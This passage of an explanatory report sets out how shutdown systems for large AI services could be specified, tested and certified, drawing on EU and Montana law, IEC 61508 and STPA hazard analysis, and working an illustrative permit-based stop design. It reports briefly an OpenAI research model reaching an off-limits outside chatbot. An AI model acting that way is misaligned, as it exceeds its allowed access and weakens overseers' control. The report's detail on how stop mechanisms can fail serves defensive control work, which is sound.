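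Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Because the exemption depends only on the design, an old system can stay outside the rules even if its surroundings change enough to invalidate its safety case.

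The same regulation narrows "safety component" to AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI whose sole purpose is something like efficiency or automation does not qualify. The AI that cooled Google's data centres would probably not qualify because it was meant to save energy, even though a mistake could have overheated the servers.

Industrial machinery is also leaving the main high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these are due to apply by August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which the code of practice helps them meet.

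### Montana's law on critical infrastructure

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced, the bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version instead requires operators to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, one that considers a recognised framework such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. A good policy might include a tested shutdown system, but the law does not require one.

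### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

Engineers who build shutdown systems for chemical plants and other industrial sites often follow IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. The standard defines four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs:

| Level | Fails when needed (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures (more frequent or continuous use) |
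|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

To choose a level for a rarely used system, engineers can compare how often an accident would be tolerable with how often the system will have to act:

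$$\text{allowed probability of failure on demand} = \frac{\text{tolerable accidents per year}}{\text{demands per year}}.$$

Suppose society would tolerate one accident in 10,000 years. If demands come once in five years, the system can fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If they come once in 500 years, it can fail on at most one in 20, which is SIL 1. An engineer who doesn't know which rate is right can't tell which level to require. The standard requires engineers to specify the conditions in which the equipment has to work, but leaves the choice of conditions to them.

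The standard also links reliability to testing. If a switch develops hidden faults at a low rate $\lambda$ a year, and engineers test it every $T$ years and repair it at once, its average probability of failure on demand is about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2},$$

because a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With one fault in ten years, an annual test gives 5 per cent, which is SIL 1. A monthly test gives 0.4 per cent, or SIL 2. The US bill requires no tests, and its grace period matters too. If the company kept the AI running and took 30 days over each repair, that delay alone would add 0.8 percentage points, so even constant testing could not get this switch beyond SIL 2.

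These calculations deal with random hardware faults. For design faults, including all software bugs, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that grow stricter with each level. A SIL 3 label on shutdown software therefore means that its makers followed the methods for that level, not that anyone has measured a failure rate below one in 1,000. The standard also requires assessors to be more independent at higher levels. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

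IEC 61508 suits a non-learned fallback much better than the AI that the fallback guards. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. In 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems. The report sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them fully, partly with extra measures, or not at all. The designs it discusses include a conventional supervisor that keeps an AI within safe limits, the approach that ASTM's F3269 takes for aircraft. The report offers guidance and sets no reliability target. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn that guidance into requirements.

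### Does any of them set a design hazard or a reliability?

| Instrument | What must exist | What it must withstand | How anyone checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Means to stop the model, cut off users and shut it down | Not stated | Audit after a shutdown order | Bill in committee |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | A stop function where appropriate; backup plans are optional | Errors and faults, with no stated severity | Conformity assessment, often by the provider | In force, but these duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
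| Montana's Right to Compute Act | A risk management policy | Not stated | No test prescribed | In force |
| IEC 61508 | A safety function with an integrity level | Whatever its engineers specify | Calculation, periodic tests and independent assessment | Voluntary in general |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing, as it is guidance | Not stated | No assessment prescribed | Published in 2024 |

None of the five documents specifies a design hazard for an AI shutdown system. Only IEC 61508 has a scale of required reliability, and someone else has to choose the level. American nuclear regulators went further for earthquakes, with a formula that converts a hazard curve into a design ground motion. AI has no such curve, but lawmakers could still list conditions in which a shutdown switch must work, such as a power cut, a network failure or an AI that holds an administrator's password, without knowing how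 often each one occurs.

### Fixing the acceptable failure rate in public

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. It proposes that a public authority fix an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and a domain $\varepsilon$, the range of input variation that the certificate covers, before the developer tests whether the system meets them. Engineers can measure a failure rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many failures other people should accept. Levy and Perl compare $\delta$ to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility.

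The proposed test measures neural networks. For a network that looks for pedestrians, it works like this:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, within the limits of $\varepsilon$.
2. For each copy, record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution, and rescale them if they do not.
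4. Use the normal curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake.
5. Repeat this for a random sample of images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

On a 300-neuron network for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates came within 1 per cent of an exact count and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That is impressive, but a method can be accurate to 1 per cent and still be far too coarse for very rare failures. For an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl suggest aviation's target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Their margin for error comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To keep it below $t$ with 99 per cent confidence, a developer needs

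$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}$$

images. A margin of one in 1,000 takes 2.3 million images, compared with about 4,600 ordinary tests without a failure. A margin of one in a billion takes $2.3 \times 10^{18}$, which would keep a computer that handled a million images a second busy for about 73,000 years. The braking example reports no measured failure rate, and it compares a target per hour with a probability per altered image. Starting only from correctly classified images also leaves out pedestrians the network misses to begin with.

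The normal curve is an assumption about the tail of the distribution, which matters most and which testers see least. Language models' scores on text with random typing errors often fail the check in step 3. When that happens, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing $\varepsilon$ until the scores fit and disclosing which conditions the certificate no longer covers. Narrowing $\varepsilon$ weakens the first stage, because the authority was supposed to choose the domain for its relevance to safety, not for ease of testing. The method also excludes attackers and events unlike those in the chosen domain.

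Even so, an authority could use the first stage for a non-learned shutdown system, and engineers could replace the second with the proofs and failure-free tests that suit simple equipment. Levy and Perl weight the failure probability in each condition, such as glare or a scratched lens, by how common that condition is, then add up the results. An authority that doesn't know those weights could instead require the system to meet $\delta$ in every condition separately, as with a gap test when nobody knows how many demands fall in the gap. The limit would then hold for any mix of the listed conditions, though the authority would still have to justify its list.

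## What would certifying the shutdown of a large AI service involve?

An AI company could draw up such a list for its own shutdown system, test the system in every condition and publish the results. Developers have published little about how they would stop their services and almost nothing about how reliably they could do it.

### What developers have published

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a survey that five AI companies answered. The Institute asked whether they had tested a worldwide rollback to an earlier model within 12 hours, and whether they had held a full live emergency drill in the past year. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked both. OpenAI ticked neither, but wrote that it can roll back models worldwide and had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Anthropic referred readers to its safety documents. The published table shows no answer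 from Google DeepMind or Meta. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked the same question a year earlier, xAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) reported a tested rollback, but none of the three companies whose answers were published reported a live drill. A rollback differs from a shutdown because it swaps one model for another and leaves the service running.

The most detailed public account, OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026), describes a system that stops jobs on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identification number. Before a model produces any output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output. OpenAI put the check in this software because its researchers' own programs vary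 too much, and change too often, to hold a critical safeguard. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores each permission briefly instead of checking every time.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has released no independent test results under different conditions, and no figures on how often it has used the system, Control Room, or how many stops were false alarms. A stopped job's own program may keep running, though without the model. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate tools for taking its public models offline.

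The 35 seconds begin only once someone decides to stop. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot that should have been off limits. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If they take the full 30 minutes, eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the response by only 2 per cent. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* reports that the company wants its monitors to shut down activity automatically in sufficiently serious cases.

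### Step 1: State the function and the safe state

Suppose a company runs AI agents that answer email, update records and make payments for 2,000 business customers. The agents run in twelve data centres, and the company must be able to stop all of them within 60 seconds. (All figures about this company, here and in the steps that follow, are illustrative.)

The company first specifies in writing that, within 60 seconds of a command from the duty officer, the shutdown function must stop every agent in all twelve centres from receiving model output or acting on outside systems. The 60 seconds start when the officer gives the command, so a separate rule has to limit how long the officer may take to decide.

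Reaching the safe state takes more than stopping the agents. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction, which may go through even after the agent stops. The company therefore records every external action before an agent takes it. After a stop, staff use this record to undo what they can and to tell customers about the rest. Some tasks are also dangerous to interrupt. An agent might delete a customer's old record and stop before writing the new one, so the database must accept both changes or neither.

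Letting agents finish their tasks first would avoid much of this repair work, but the stopping time would then depend on the agents. The company instead cuts them off immediately and repairs the damage afterwards.

Customers also need a way to manage without the agents. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt business workflows. If 40 of the 2,000 customers have no other way to do the work, the company should help them find one or stop accepting those tasks. One reason is that an officer who knows a shutdown will close a clinic may hesitate to order it.

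Restarting can also be hazardous. OpenAI describes an outage that began after a protective circuit breaker paused some scheduling operations. Automated systems kept queueing changes based on outdated information, and when the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several model servers out of service. The hypothetical company therefore discards its queue after a stop and restarts one data centre at a time.

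### Step 2: Find the hazards

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) looks for hazards in how people, software and machines direct one another, as well as in broken parts. This suits AI because, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out, an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. The analysis has four steps:

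1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask how it could cause harm by being absent, wrong, badly timed or too long or short.
4. Work out what could lead to each of these cases, and what could stop a correct command from taking effect.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The paper also applies the third step to the shutdown of an AI agent, and the table applies it to the hypothetical company.

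| How the stop command can be unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Two managers each expect the other to act | One named officer is on duty at all times |
| Someone gives it needlessly | A false alarm halts every customer's work | The officer can stop one customer or one centre first |
| It comes too late | The officer waits for an executive's approval | The officer may act alone |
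| It lasts too long, or ends too soon | Nobody knows who may restart the service | A second named person approves the restart |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examined AI developers' public safety frameworks and other documents. It found a named role that is allowed to expand a model's use before a full audit, but none responsible for pausing or restricting it. Developers may have assigned that responsibility privately.

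Carlucci and colleagues then applied STPA to AI coding agents working inside a generic AI company. One of their eight hazards is a system whose dependencies prevent safe rollback or shutdown, and they derive three constraints from it:

- The system must never have dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown.
- If it acquires one, it must detect the problem and restore the ability to stop before the AI continues any work that affects safety.
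- If the inability to stop has already caused losses, the company must shut down or isolate the AI by other means, such as disconnecting the network, and redesign the system before using it again.

Meeting the first constraint requires a complete list of dependencies, which is hard to compile. In July 2025, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*, a faulty change to a system that mainly managed low-priority work also disrupted public services, because the system managed some of those services' models too.

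The second constraint seems circular, since a system that has lost its means of stopping cannot stop itself. The hypothetical company solves this with permits that expire. A small, non-learned stop controller in each data centre issues permits that last 15 seconds. Without a valid permit, the servers produce no model output and a gateway closes all connections to outside systems, which takes up to 5 seconds. The controller issues permits only while it receives regular signals from the company's command centres, and stops after 20 seconds without one. If a command never reaches a data centre, its agents therefore stop within

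$$20 + 15 + 5 = 40 \text{ seconds}.$$

The company also requires the stop controllers to be independent of the AI. They share no accounts, software or network with the agents, no agent has permission to change them, and they never wait for an agent's agreement.

STPA can find a flaw in this design even if every device meets its specification. Suppose a signal from either of two command centres keeps the agents running. An officer at the first centre orders a stop during a network fault, when one data centre receives signals only from the second. The second centre's routine signals keep the agents in that data centre running. The company can fix this by requiring signals from both centres, but then losing either for 20 seconds stops the whole service. If each fails for that long once every two years, the fix adds about one needless shutdown a year.

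STPA gives no assurance that the list of hazards is complete. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and reduced them to around 30 general types, which they call candidates. They add that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards. STPA also produces no probabilities, so it can be used when the hazard distribution is unknown but cannot support a failure rate.

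### Step 3: Choose the design hazards and margins

The company next decides what the shutdown system must withstand. It doesn't know how often each hazard occurs, but past outages show what can happen. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes one from 11 December 2024. OpenAI had installed new monitoring software on all its computer clusters, and every machine began sending requests that took a lot of computing to process to the *control plane*, the software that manages a cluster. In most of the large clusters, the control plane failed under the load.

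Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they could not remove the faulty software without the control plane. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes later, and the last after more than four hours. A trial on a test cluster had not revealed the problem, because it appeared only above a certain cluster size. A stop command that used the same control plane would probably have been blocked too.

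The running services could run without the control plane only until their stored network addresses expired over the next 20 minutes. OpenAI has since worked to make the services less dependent on the control plane, and promised to give engineers emergency access in any circumstances. Reducing this dependence improves reliability, but it could also let a service run longer while engineers are locked out, which makes a separate route for the stop command more important.

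The hypothetical company chooses five design hazards. For each, it looks for a natural upper limit, so it doesn't have to estimate how often worse cases occur.

| Design hazard | Severity to withstand (illustrative) | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The management network fails at peak load | 400,000 agents at once | The hardware cannot run more |
| Data centres become unreachable | Any number, up to all twelve | Each centre stops by itself |
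| A command centre fails | Either or both | Loss of the signal stops the agents |
| Mains power fails during a stop | All twelve centres at once | There are only twelve |
| A software update is half finished | Any mixture of two versions | The installer refuses a third |

If the busiest hour so far had 240,000 agents, the first limit is two-thirds higher than that. The slowest stop should take 40 seconds, which leaves a margin of 20 seconds within the permitted 60.

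The company then looks for cliff edges, where a small fault would make the shutdown fail completely. A slightly slower network only uses up a little of the spare time, but a server whose clock has stopped would keep accepting its last permit indefinitely. The gateway therefore needs its own timer, preferably of a different design, so that one fault does not disable both.

### Step 4: Decide what existing evidence is worth

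The company can count its records from earlier tests toward certification if the equipment is unchanged, the earlier conditions were at least as severe, and the company knows how well each test was done and what it left out.

| Existing evidence (illustrative) | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' certificates for the circuit breakers | The breakers open at their rated current | Whether batteries or generators keep the servers on |
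| 40 failover drills | How quickly the network detects a lost centre | Whether agents stop or just move elsewhere |
| Six worldwide model rollbacks | Commands reach all twelve centres | Whether they arrive fast enough, and whether anything stops |
| A proof of the stop controller's program | The timing is correct for that version | Whether every output needs a permit |
| 500 stops on a small test cluster | The steps run in the right order | Whether they still work at full size |

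The failover drills are the easiest to misread. *What is a kill switch* (The Indian Express, 2026) notes that large data centres have backup systems that preserve their workloads in an outage. A successful drill shows that work survives the loss of one centre, usually by moving to another. During a shutdown this is a hazard, because agents stopped at one centre might restart at the next. The drills therefore provide useful network timings, but they are not evidence that the service can be stopped.

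### Step 5: Test the gaps

A shutdown drill needs a strict definition of success. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", which check that agents can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. It recommends testing agents while they work as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group does. The company should also check from outside, for instance by looking for new transactions in a test bank account. The company's own dashboard might show the agents as stopped while a connected service is still carrying out their earlier instructions.

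If the shutdown passes 300 drills without a failure, the company can use the earlier rule for failure-free tests to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the shutdown fails at most about once in 100 stops. The claim applies only to conditions like those of the drills. If the company held them all at night, when few agents are running, they provide little evidence of how the shutdown would perform at the busiest hour.

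How much of the service each drill stopped also matters. If the 300 drills each stopped a single data centre, the 1 per cent limit applies to one centre, and the chance that at least one of the twelve keeps running could be as high as 12 per cent. Lowering that to 1 per cent would take about 3,600 single-centre drills. The company could stop each centre in turn every night for 300 nights, while the other eleven take over its work. This calculation assumes that the centres are alike and stop as reliably together as they do alone. Twelve monthly shutdowns of the whole service would help to check the second assumption, but on their own they support a limit of only about 22 per cent.

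Covering the design hazards requires more drills. Dividing 300 full drills equally among five hazards leaves 60 for each, which supports a limit of about 5 per cent. The company can claim no lower limit than that, since nobody knows which hazard will coincide with a real emergency. Supporting a limit of 1 per cent under each hazard would take 1,500 full drills, or about four years at one a night, and the company would probably replace much of its equipment in that time.

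Testing alone is therefore a poor way to establish the claim for extreme conditions. The permit design offers a better one, because the 40-second limit applies however often each hazard occurs, as long as a few assumptions are true. The gap tests can target those assumptions directly:

- Engineers stop a server's clock and check that the gateway still closes.
- They disconnect the management network in a full-sized data centre, first at a quarter of its capacity and then at half and full capacity, to see whether stopping takes longer as the load grows.
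- They order a stop while work is moving from one centre to another.
- They search for any route by which a model could produce output without a permit.

The last test is the hardest to finish, because failing to find a route does not prove that none exists. Sending all output through one gateway makes the search much smaller.

### Step 6: Write the certificate

If the tests succeed, the certificate might read as follows.

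| Part | Wording (all figures illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Function | Within 60 seconds of the duty officer's command, no agent in the twelve data centres receives model output or acts on an outside system |
| Conditions | Up to 400,000 agents, under any of the five design hazards |
| Measured reliability | At most one failure in 100 stops, with 95% confidence, in conditions like those of the night drills |
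| Reliability under the design hazards | No measured rate; the claim rests on the design and the gap tests |
| Exclusions | Time taken to decide; actions already sent; copies of the model on other companies' computers; hazards not on the list |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the company adds a data centre, an outside connection or hardware for more agents, changes the stop controller, or has a drill that takes over 50 seconds |

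The two reliability entries are separate because a reader might otherwise apply the 1 per cent figure to a network failure at peak load, which the company has tested far fewer times.

The certificate should also state how confident the assessors are in the whole argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. They needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion. With 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only 65 to 70 per cent. The shutdown argument also depends on several conditions all holding, including correct timers, a complete gateway and representative drills. Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate lines of argument for the same claim might help. The company could train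 staff at each site to disconnect the servers by hand, but this would take longer than 60 seconds, so it would support a second claim with a longer time limit.

AI companies replace their models often, so a certificate that lapsed with each release would soon be useless. The expiry conditions above therefore refer to limits and connections instead of a particular model. The stop controller works the same way whichever model is running, so the existing certificate can cover a new model that stays within 400,000 agents and needs no new outside connections. Before the release, someone still has to confirm both conditions and check that the new model does not start tasks that are more dangerous to interrupt.
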